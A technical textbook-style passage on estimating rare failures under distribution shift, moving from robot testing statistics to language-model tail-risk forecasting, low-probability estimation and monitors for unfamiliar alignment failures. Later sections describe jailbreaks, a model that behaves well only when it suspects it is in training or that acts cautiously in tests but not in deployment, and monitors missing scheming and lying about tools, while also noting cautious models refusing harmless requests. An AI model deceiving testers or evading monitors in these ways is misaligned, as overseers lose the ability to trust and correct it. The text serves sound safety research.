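To use the guarantees for a fixed policy, an owner needs to know how far Q is from P and how badly the policy does on the parameters that gain probability. The delivery robot's owner needed to know the loss on each kind of floor and the share of ice in both buildings to predict the rise from 0.0258 to 0.078. In practice, the owner has to estimate these from a limited number of trials, and ordinary testing gives the least information about the rarest conditions.

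### How many trials a rare failure takes

A parameter with probability p turns up about once in 1/p draws. Suppose a tester runs n independent trials on P and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were u, the chance of this would be $(1-u)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of u at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-u)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad u\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

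After 300 test deliveries without a crash, the robot's crash rate could still be as high as 1%. If 1% of those deliveries were icy, the robot might crash on every icy floor, and in a building with 10% ice it would then crash on a tenth of its deliveries. In general, after n test deliveries without a crash, the upper limit on the crash rate in deployment is 3k/n, provided no parameter becomes more than k times as common there. When k is 10, the tester needs 3,000 deliveries without a crash to bring that limit down to 1%.

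Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to test-drive at least 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, it would need 300 million miles without an at-fault accident to be 95% confident that the rate is below one per 100 million. In their simulations, a humanoid robot trained for just under 300,000 episodes fell about once in 110,000, so a tester would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall. Of 50 versions of the policy saved during training, 36 never fell in the random tests, so those tests could not show which of the 36 was the most reliable.

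To estimate failure rates far below 3/n, the tester must either seek out hard conditions or extrapolate from more common failures, as researchers have tried with language models.

### Choosing hard cases on purpose

An owner who suspects ice can test on ice directly. After 300 icy deliveries without a crash, the upper limit on the crash rate on ice is about 1%. It would take about 30,000 draws from P to get that many icy deliveries.

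Such tests contain far more ice than the robot will meet, so their plain average is misleading. Importance weighting corrects for this. If the tester draws parameters from a distribution R, each loss gets a weight equal to the parameter's probability in deployment divided by its probability in the test:

$$\hat L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{Q(\theta_i)}{R(\theta_i)}\,L(\pi,\theta_i).$$

If half of the robot's tests are on ice, an icy delivery has a weight of 0.10 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2 and a dry one has a weight of 1.8. The expected result is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.02 = 0.078, the correct mean for the new building. Weights of 0.02 and 1.98 would give the training mean from the same trials. The estimate is correct on average as long as R includes every parameter that adds to the mean loss under Q.

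Uesato and colleagues use this method when nobody knows in advance which conditions are hard. They train a network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions, such as a race track's shape or the humanoid's initial pose. The final policy fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network learns from the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the policy. The tester then draws starting conditions from P and runs each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted chance of failure. With perfect predictions, this minimizes the variance of the estimate. If the tester used the predicted chance itself, conditions that cause only occasional failures would get too few trials, each with a very large weight.

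The table gives the number of episodes each approach needed. The figures for finding a failure are medians over five policies.

| Task | Driving, random tests | Driving, predictor | Humanoid, random tests | Humanoid, predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the failure rate within a factor of 3, with 95% confidence | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

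For the humanoid, the predictor reduced the testing needed to find a failure by a factor of about 3,100, but reduced the testing needed to estimate the failure rate by a factor of only 34. A search can stop at the first failure, whereas an estimate has to cover every kind. If the predictor overlooks one kind, the tester rarely samples it, so most estimates are too low and an occasional one is far too high. The approach also depends on early versions of the policy failing in similar ways to the final one. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside it as a safeguard, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

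### When the weights become too uneven

The owner can also reuse old trials from P by reweighting them to match Q. When ice goes from 1% to 10%, each icy trial has a weight of 10 and each dry one a weight of 0.91. A few heavily weighted trials then have a large influence on the result, so the old data are worth less than the same number of fresh trials. The usual measure of their worth is the effective sample size,

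$$\frac{n}{1+\chi^2(Q\|P)}.$$

The robot's chi-squared divergence is 0.818, so 1,000 old trials are worth about 550 new ones. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) also relates the number of samples needed for an accurate estimate to this divergence.

If ice had made up only 0.01% of training, the divergence would be about 100 and the effective sample size of the 1,000 trials would be about 10. Even that is optimistic, because there is a 90% chance that none of the trials involved ice. Every trial would then have the same weight, and an owner who calculated the effective sample size from those weights would get 1,000, the highest possible value.

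Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove another rule in *The sample size required in importance sampling*. In a fairly general setting, the required number of samples is about $e^{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}$. In the example with 0.01% ice, this comes to about 2, which is too few to learn anything about ice. The rule works well when the logarithm of the weight is usually close to its average, but here the logarithm is about −0.1 for dry floors and 6.9 for ice. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that the chi-squared divergence is sensitive to rare, very large weights, whereas the KL divergence dampens them by averaging their logarithms. The chi-squared figure is therefore the better choice for an owner worried about a rare floor.

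### Estimating the distance with a classifier

Reweighting requires the probabilities under both distributions, but an owner may have only recordings from training and from the new site. A classifier can then give a lower bound on the total variation (TV) distance. Suppose it labels a set A of parameters as "deployment" and everything else as "training". Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two groups, is

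$$\frac{Q(A)+1-P(A)}{2}=\frac{1+Q(A)-P(A)}{2}\le\frac{1+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{2}.$$

The best possible classifier reaches this limit. For the robot, it labels icy floors as deployment and all other floors as training, which is correct for 10% of deployment floors and 99% of training floors. Its balanced accuracy is 54.5%, which gives a TV distance of 2 × 0.545 − 1 = 0.09.

Any other classifier gives a smaller estimate. According to *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024), the estimate is too low by twice the gap between the classifier's error and the lowest possible error, so an extra error of 2 percentage points lowers the estimate by 0.04. A classifier can therefore prove that a shift is large, but not that it is small. This is a serious limitation because the guarantees for a fixed policy need an upper bound on the distance.

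Chance also affects the classifier's accuracy on a finite sample. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, subtract a margin to allow for this and show that the usual cutoff of 50% can miss a rare change. In their example, P is a bell-shaped cloud of points in 12 dimensions, and Q replaces 1% of it with points from a cloud some distance away. They drew 10,000 points from each and trained a classifier on separate data. With a cutoff of 50%, the classifier labelled 4,879 points from P and 4,850 from Q as coming from Q, so it found no difference. With a cutoff of 70%, it labelled 13 points from P and 75 from Q as coming from Q, a difference that chance would rarely produce. A version of their method that adapts the cutoff to the data gave a lower bound of 0.0022, which is less than a quarter of the true TV distance of just under 0.01.

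The TV distance can also be small when the relative increase in the hard share is large. If ice goes from 0.01% to 1% of deliveries, it becomes 100 times as common, but the TV distance is only 0.0099 and the best classifier has a balanced accuracy of 50.5%. The robot's mean loss rises by less than 0.006, while its worst-1% average rises from 0.026 to 0.60. A rise in ice from 40% to 41% would be almost as hard for a classifier to detect and would leave the worst-1% average unchanged.

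### Correcting simulated results for a shift

An owner can estimate how much the distribution of losses might change without measuring the distance between environments. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) take this approach in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*. They use n independent simulated episodes to calculate upper limits on the mean, quantile and tail average of a policy's loss, and on its failure probability. The limits hold with a chosen confidence 1 − δ and do not depend on the robot's complexity, but the basic version assumes that the simulator matches reality exactly.

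For the tail average, they move a fraction

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the probability from the lowest simulated losses to the highest possible loss, then calculate the tail average of the result. This is the same calculation that bounds the tail average after a TV shift of size ε. Sampling error, in effect, counts as a small shift in the worst direction.

Vincent and colleagues measure a real shift by the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance α, the largest drop at any threshold in the share of episodes whose loss stays within that threshold. If the true distance is at most α, replacing ε with ε + α keeps the limit valid. For a quantile, they use a higher percentile of the simulated losses. If α is 0.03, for example, they use the limit for the 98th percentile instead of the 95th. The limit on the failure probability rises by α. Because α is measured on losses, it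 can also cover changes such as worn tyres, which a comparison of floors would miss.

Bounding the tail average tightly takes a lot of data. If the robot's owner simulates 1,000 deliveries, ten of them on ice, and wants 95% confidence, ε is 0.039, so the bound counts more than three-quarters of the worst 5% as losses of 1. The upper limit on the worst-5% average is then 0.89, compared with a true value of 0.136, before any allowance for a shift. Reducing ε to 0.005 would take about 60,000 deliveries. The mean is easier to bound. Even with an allowance of 0.09 for the move to the new building, its upper limit is 0.15, about twice the actual loss of 0.078.

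Vincent and colleagues tested the correction on simulated robots by changing how much the robots' starting positions varied. For a four-legged robot called Ant, they used allowances of 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. Whenever the failure probability rose by no more than the allowance, the limit held at least as often as promised. For the Half-Cheetah robot, the predicted loss of confidence was too pessimistic when the starting positions became less varied, because that shift was harmless. The researchers could measure the shift by running more simulations, but an owner can't do this before deployment, and they acknowledge that choosing α may be difficult.

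### Alarms for harmful shifts

Once the robot is in use, its own losses are evidence of a shift. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, raise an alarm only if a shift has increased the policy's mean loss. They train the policy by a method that also gives an upper limit on its mean loss over the whole training distribution. After n episodes in new environments, one of their two detectors raises an alarm if

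$$\text{average loss}>\text{training limit}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}}.$$

The last term accounts for chance variation in the new episodes. The chance of a false alarm is at most δ' plus the chance that the training limit is wrong. The method assumes that the new environments are independent draws from one distribution and that the robot can measure its loss after each episode. A matching test can indicate that the mean loss has not risen. If neither test is conclusive, the result is "unknown".

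In one experiment, a robot arm learned to grasp 500 simulated mugs, with a limit of 0.10 on its mean failure rate. When bowls replaced the mugs, the detectors raised an alarm after four attempts in simulation and three on a real arm. In another experiment, a drone learned to fly around obstacles. The researchers then rearranged the obstacles in a way that barely changed the drone's mean loss. Their detectors raised an alarm on 0.1% of the test sets, while two standard detectors that use the policy network's outputs did so on 98.6% and 100%. The researchers' detectors also detected a strong wind from a fan, which the drone's depth images could not show, but ten real flights through narrower gaps were not enough to trigger an alarm.

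A smaller rise takes much longer to detect. If the delivery robot's owner knew the training mean exactly and allowed a 4% chance of a false alarm, the margin would shrink to the actual rise of 0.052 only after about 590 deliveries, including about 59 on ice. Counting icy floors would be much faster. The probability of three or more in 50 deliveries is 1.4% at 1% ice and 89% at 10% ice. But the count works only if the owner already knows that ice is the problem, and it would also raise an alarm for a robot that handles ice well. Farid and colleagues note that their detector needs the robot to incur losses first, and suggest using predicted losses in future work.

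### The smallest shift that causes unacceptable loss

It is often easier to say what loss would be unacceptable than how far Q might be from P. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, therefore fix a threshold y for the mean loss and find the smallest shift that reaches it. They call the size of that shift the policy's stability:

$$I_y=\min_Q\{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P):L(\pi,Q)\ge y\}=\max_{\lambda\ge0}\left\{\lambda y-\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\lambda L(\pi,\theta)}\big]\right\}.$$

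The second form needs only a sample of losses and a search over one number, λ. The worst shift multiplies each environment's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{\lambda L}$, so the environments with the highest losses get the largest factors.

The table compares the delivery robot's existing policy with the cautious one, whose losses are 0.05 on dry floors and 0.20 on ice.

| Highest acceptable mean loss | Ice needed to reach it, existing | Stability, existing | Ice needed to reach it, cautious | Stability, cautious |
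|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.060 | 6.9% | 0.076 | 6.7% | 0.071 |
| 0.078 | 10% | 0.144 | 18.7% | 0.386 |
| 0.100 | 13.8% | 0.243 | 33.3% | 0.905 |

The existing policy is slightly more stable at a threshold of 0.06, but the cautious policy is more stable at higher thresholds, by a margin that grows as the threshold rises. The choice of threshold can therefore change which policy looks safer.

Namkoong and colleagues applied the measure to a server that handles three types of job, where the cost of a job grows with the square of the time it spends in the system. On the training distribution, a scheduling policy learned by a neural network had a mean cost about 2% below that of a simple rule based on waiting time and service speed. But at a threshold of about twice the network's mean cost, the simple rule was more stable, with a stability of 0.236 compared with 0.225 for the network. The gap grew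 at higher thresholds. They also simulated five shifts, including a sudden surge of jobs and a gradual slowdown of the server, and found the simple rule considerably more robust.

Like the KL divergence, the measure covers only shifts within the training support. It is also hardest to estimate for severe losses. Namkoong and colleagues prove that, for a family of unbounded losses, the error of even the best estimator shrinks more slowly than the usual $1/\sqrt n$ once the threshold is high enough. That result does not apply to losses between 0 and 1, but a sample can still miss the tail. If the owner's sample contains no ice, its highest loss is 0.02, so no reweighting can raise the average loss to 0.078, and the estimated stability is infinite.

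### Choosing the worst levels and the best policies

Even a large sample can give a biased tail average if the tester uses the same episodes to find the worst environments and to score them. In an example from Gilewicz and colleagues, with four episodes on each of 2,000 equally hard levels, the estimated success rate on the worst 25% of levels is 0.19 instead of 0.5. They correct this by ranking the levels on one set of episodes and scoring them on another, which is called cross-fitting. The full method also swaps the two sets and averages the results, which gives 0.49.

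More episodes reduce the bias slowly. With 100 episodes per level, the naive success rate would still be only about 0.44.

When the levels really do differ, cross-fitting underestimates the worst-25% loss, because a noisy ranking leaves out some of the worst levels. Suppose a quarter of the levels have a loss of 0.75 and the rest have a loss of 0.25. With four episodes per set, the naive estimate of the worst-25% loss is about 0.80 and the cross-fitted estimate is about 0.63, while the true value is 0.75. On average, the two estimates always bracket the true value, so it makes sense to report both.

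Picking the best-looking of several policies makes the result too optimistic. Vincent and colleagues show that if a tester calculates a 95% limit for each of 20 policies and keeps the policy with the lowest limit, the confidence in that limit can fall to 36%. Restoring it to 95% requires about 99.7% confidence in each separate limit. The 3/n rule then becomes roughly 6/n, which doubles the number of failure-free trials needed for each policy.

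### Outside the calibrated range

Some systems use test results to decide when a robot should refuse to act. In *BOKBO*, Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026) study simulated robot arms that follow written instructions. For each decision, the arm's policy generates several candidate movements by adding random noise to an action, and a scoring system picks one. A second network predicts the risk that this movement would use unsafe force, and the arm abstains if the risk is above a limit. The researchers set the limit on a separate set of decisions, aiming for at most 5% of the movements the arm carries out to be unsafe.

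The formula that sets the limit controls unsafe movements as a share of all decisions, including those where the arm abstains. If the arm acts in 78% of cases, up to 0.05 ÷ 0.78 = 6.4% of its movements could be unsafe. In the main tests, the rate had a median of 2.7% and was below 5% in 86% of the random splits of the data.

Singh and colleagues calibrated the system with noise levels from 0.02 to 0.20 and then tested it beyond that range. At a noise level of 0.20, the median unsafe share of executed movements was 4.4%. It exceeded the 5% target at 0.21, reaching 5.4%, and rose to 6.3% at 0.22, 8.7% at 0.25 and 11.2% at 0.30.

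A noise level of 0.21 never occurred in calibration, so by TV distance it is as far away as a level of 0.30. Yet the unsafe share rises gradually, by about one percentage point for the first step of 0.01 in noise. A Wasserstein bound is useful for this kind of smooth change, though the tests cannot rule out a sudden jump for other robots or other kinds of shift. The arm also did not act less often as its movements became less safe. It acted in 84% of cases at a noise level of 0.25, compared with 78% in the main tests.

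## Rare failures of language models at deployment scale

For a language model, the environment parameter is the request and its context, which includes the operator's instructions, the earlier conversation and any documents or tools. The hard share is the fraction of requests on which the model fails badly, for example by explaining how to make a weapon.

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. The loss on a request is therefore the probability of a harmful answer, and a single answer gives little information about it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When the models always chose the most probable next word, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6%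 of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

### More requests or different requests

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that a model fails on every hard request and on no others, so its failure rate equals the hard share p. The chance of at least one failure in n independent requests is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

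Suppose a developer tests the model on 10,000 requests and then releases it to users who send a million.

| Failure rate | Chance of a failure in 10,000 tests | Chance of a failure in 1,000,000 uses | Expected failures in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 63% | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 99.995% | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | almost 100% | 100 |

If the model fails on 1 in 100,000 requests, the test has a 90% chance of finding no failures, yet deployment will almost certainly produce one. This is only because deployment handles many more requests. The model, the mixture of requests, the average loss and the tail average are all the same as in the test.

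A shift changes the failure rate itself. If a trick for bypassing the model's refusals spreads online, the rate might rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, and the same million requests would then produce about 100 failures instead of 10. A larger test on the old mixture of requests would show the effect of volume but not of the shift, which the developer can measure only by testing on recent requests.

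The shift in this example adds 90 failures per million requests, yet its total variation (TV) distance can be as small as 0.00009. In general, a shift can add up to n × TV failures over n requests, so a TV distance of 0.01 allows up to 10,000 more failures per million.

If a language model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, or 3 in 10,000. At that rate, it would fail about 300 times in a million uses. If all the failures come from hard requests, and those become ten times as common in deployment, it could fail about 3,000 times.

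Angell and colleagues use the example in the table's first row and approximate the chance of at least one failure as np, which gives 1. The approximation is accurate only when np is well below 1, and the correct figure for this example is 0.63. They also found that rewording a request, with no intent to trick the model, can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A change in how users phrase their requests may therefore be enough to change the failure rate.

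### The argument for a worst-case limit

Some AI safety researchers argue that a low failure rate is not enough. Their argument has three premises:

1. A powerful AI system could do irreversible damage in a single failure, before anyone could step in.
2. Good average performance in training guarantees something only about the training distribution, and even there it permits rare failures.
3. In use, the system will meet new kinds of input as well as a very large number of inputs.

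They conclude that safety requires a bound on the strict worst case, which is the worst failure the system could have on any input it might receive, however improbable.

The second premise is sound, since a policy with a low average loss can still fail completely on hard inputs if they are rare enough. The third is hard to dispute for a model with millions of users. Most of the disagreement is about the first, which applies only to some failures. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* uses "catastrophic" to mean behaviour that must never occur in the real world. This includes destroying all life on Earth but not a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian.

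Supporters of the argument sometimes narrow it further, to failures in which a model competently pursues the wrong goal, like the mouse that runs skilfully to the corner and ignores the cheese. They worry less about a model that misunderstands a strange request and produces nonsense, because its errors don't systematically serve any goal. A limit on failures of the first kind might be achievable even if a limit on all failures is not.

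It may be impossible to verify that a language model has no rare failures. There are far too many possible requests to test, and an adversarial search can't rule out failures it misses. Minimax-regret training has the same limitation. A mathematical proof could in principle cover every input, but such proofs are extremely hard to produce for large networks.

A proof also needs a precise definition of failure, and nobody knows how to write one for "a plan that leads to large-scale harm". The Alignment Research Center suggests detecting such failures with a weaker, trusted model that has more time to examine each action than the stronger model had to propose it. It acknowledges that a much smarter model might find harmful actions that the detector could not recognize.

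Another reply, convincing for most of what chatbots do, is that people can correct many failures after they occur. If a chatbot gives a bad recipe or a rude answer, the developer can retrain it, and the total harm is roughly the number of failures times the harm of each. The failure rate is then the right thing to reduce, and it would be a mistake to spend more effort on a one-in-a-billion failure than on an equally harmful one that happens daily. This reply does not apply to damage that nobody can undo, which becomes a more serious concern as models act for themselves instead of only writing text.

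A developer could accept a very low probability of failure instead of requiring a guarantee. Keeping the chance of any catastrophe below 1% over ten billion requests would require a failure rate below about one in a trillion. No developer can verify a rate that low by ordinary sampling, so researchers have looked for ways to extrapolate from smaller samples.

### Forecasting the worst requests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from requests that came closest to causing a failure. For each test request, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This gives useful information even if the model never misbehaved in the test. They then convert each probability u to a score,

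$$\psi=-\log(-\log u),$$

and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each one is. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that for many distributions these points lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast of the highest score among many more requests.

For example, suppose the line passes through an elicitation probability of 0.0001 for the top 1% of requests and 0.001 for the top 0.1%. These probabilities are 4 and 3 orders of magnitude below 1. Because the line is straight on this scale, the number of orders of magnitude shrinks by the same factor, here 0.75, each time requests become ten times rarer.

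| Requests in deployment | Orders of magnitude below 1 | Forecast for the worst request |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.006 |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 0.05 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000.

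The straight-line forecasts had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

The method did better at forecasting how often requests would exceed an elicitation probability that few or no test requests had exceeded. Its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 6 or 7, whereas the bell curve's were off by a factor of thousands. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in the whole deployment. As the volume formula predicts, that chance could be high even when no single request was likely to produce a harmful answer.

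Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 0.5 in 75% of cases.

#### Where the straight line fails

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), a follow-up first released in May 2026, found that the forecasts can be badly wrong even without a shift. Schwarzer and Niekum took real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

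In one case, chosen for its large error, the forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude. It extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050, only about eight times as many. The two groups came from a random split of the same prompts, so distribution shift cannot explain the error.

Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors to three causes. One is chance variation in the highest test scores, which on average makes a line through ten points too steep and the forecast too high. Another is that the true tail may curve, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The third is that a rare kind of request may be missing from the test, which makes the forecast too low. Suppose one request in 5,000 uses a new kind of attack. A test of 1,000 requests has an 82% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 would contain about 20. The line would then describe only ordinary requests, and no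 other way of extrapolating from them could show how the model responds to the attack.

They therefore propose training the model itself to have a tail that is easier to forecast. In a game where users try to extract a secret password, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. But such training can also make the model less safe while improving the forecast. Without a safeguard against raising the risk, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5.

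### When the requests change

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution, and leave the effect of a shift to later work. They hope past requests will often be representative of future ones, but note that attackers may adapt and users may find new uses for a model.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested a distribution shift in the password game. They based the forecast on the mildest family of prompts and then deployed the model on other families. The forecast's squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Training for a forecastable tail worked about as well under this shift as without it, but it needed samples of the deployment prompts.

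A small distance between the two distributions doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. Suppose that two requests in a million now come from a new and much more dangerous kind. The TV distance is at most 0.000002, so the mean loss barely changes. But a deployment of a million requests has an 86% chance of containing at least one of them, and the forecast for the worst request doesn't account for them. Schwarzer and Niekum use a similar construction to prove that, however small the Kullback–Leibler divergence and Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, the gap between their one-in-n scores can be as large as you like for a large enough deployment.

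A limit on the density ratio is more useful, because it lets a developer treat a shift as extra volume. If no request becomes more than k times as common, no group of high-scoring requests does either. A developer who expects n requests can therefore read the line at kn instead of n. In the example above, with a million requests and k = 10, reading the line at ten million raises the forecast for the worst request from 0.05 to 0.11. The adjusted forecast still has all the errors of the original method, and no finite k covers a kind of request that could not have occurred in the test.

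### Probabilities too small to sample

Another approach is to estimate the failure rate without waiting for failures to occur. Angell and colleagues do this for a single request by adding a vector to the model's internal activations that makes harmful answers more common. They then sample answers from the altered model and use importance weighting to correct for the change. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

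That method covers the randomness in a model's answers to a known request. The Alignment Research Center works on the harder problem of requests that nobody has found. It wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output over a distribution of inputs by analysing the network's internal structure. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on 1 input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability is $(1/100)^{20}=10^{-40}$, which is far too small to estimate by sampling. Features in real networks are often not independent, which makes the probability harder to calculate.

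In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested early methods for estimating how often a particular word fragment would be a small language model's top choice. They compared importance sampling, which searches for inputs that trigger the output, with methods that fit a probability distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolate. Both approaches outperformed ordinary sampling, and importance sampling performed best.

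The ranking is less clear for the rarest outputs, with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that importance sampling often finds no input that triggers such an output, so it returns an estimate of zero. An extrapolation method that treats parts of the activations as independent avoids zeros but tends to overestimate the probability. Their method splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, if a tenth of the samples pass each of nine stages, the estimate is $10^{-9}$.

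When Parulekar and Liu penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat the strongest existing one on one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on a two-layer model. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer checking for catastrophes might prefer that bias. All of these models are tiny compared with those in commercial use, so the results are weak evidence of whether the methods would work at that scale.

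#### Deception and the choice of distribution

The Alignment Research Center hopes that estimates of very small probabilities could expose a model that behaves well only because it suspects it is in training. Even a very careful model of this kind would occasionally misjudge its situation. Testers might never find an input that causes this mistake, but a method that could detect its tiny probability would distinguish the model from a harmless one. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. He argued that examining the model's internals is more promising than testing its outputs.

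These methods account for the number of inputs in deployment better than for a shift in their distribution, because each estimate applies only to a distribution that someone has chosen. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that such an estimate may be uninformative about real use. Adding random noise to the inputs widens the distribution, but most of the new inputs are unrealistic. Testers could instead use their attack-generating process as the distribution and estimate its chance of success, even if it has never succeeded. Neither approach helps if the model misbehaves only on a particular input that the testers cannot produce.

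### Failures that a monitor has never seen

Developers also use monitors, which read a model's conversations and flag unsafe ones. If the model fails in a new way, that is a distribution shift for the monitor too. Existing monitors are hard to test for this because their training data may already include any known failure. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, therefore trained their own monitors on a restricted dataset and tested them on seven kinds of failure excluded from it.

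Their basic monitor is a guard model, a language model trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. They combined it with two detectors of unfamiliar conversations. One measures how improbable the words are under a model trained on safe conversations, and the other measures how far the guard model's activations are from their usual values. They set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows the share of unsafe conversations that two of the monitors missed.

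| Kind of failure | Guard model | Guard model with both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Lying about failed or missing tools | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Hiding the use of tools | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Insecure computer code | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Scheming | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Extreme flattery | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Trying to control the user | 0.17 | 0.10 |

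Feng and colleagues report that the average share of failures caught rose from 38.8% to 45.7% across familiar and unfamiliar failures, and from 31% to 39% for the seven unfamiliar kinds alone. The detectors helped most with jailbreaks and scheming, and hardly at all with insecure code or deception about tools. A monitor built on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with detectors added, did at least as well as a guard model about 20 times larger without them.

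The extra detection caused false alarms. When the researchers translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model flagged none of them, but the combined monitor flagged 97.8%. The 1% false-alarm rate had held only for the distribution on which they set the threshold. Most of these false alarms came from the activation-based detector. The problem takes little data to fix once someone notices it. Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to that detector's training data cut the false-alarm rate of the guard model and detector together from 98.4% to 7.6%, without reducing the share of failures they caught.

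### Training models to be cautious

A related proposal is to train the model itself to notice unfamiliar situations and act cautiously in them, by asking a person for help, declining the task or doing something known to be safe. Its supporters argue that no amount of training can teach a model to generalize correctly everywhere, because the training data may not determine the right answer. If a delivery robot has only driven along empty corridors, nothing in its experience shows whether it may push aside a box blocking its way. Asking would resolve the question with little effort, whereas a wrong guess might break something valuable.

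Caution works only if the model recognizes in time that a situation is unfamiliar. Suppose a model would fail in 100 unfamiliar situations per million requests. If it noticed 39% of them, the share of unfamiliar failures that the combined monitor caught, 61 failures would remain. If all 100 involved the kinds of deception about tools that the monitors missed, nearly all would remain. A model that flagged Swahili requests as often as the combined monitor did would also refuse or escalate almost every harmless request in that language. Some situations also offer no safe option. For example, a car in fast traffic cannot safely stop and wait for advice.

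The proposal also assumes that the model will ask. A model that can distinguish the test distribution from the deployment distribution can behave cautiously in tests but not in deployment.
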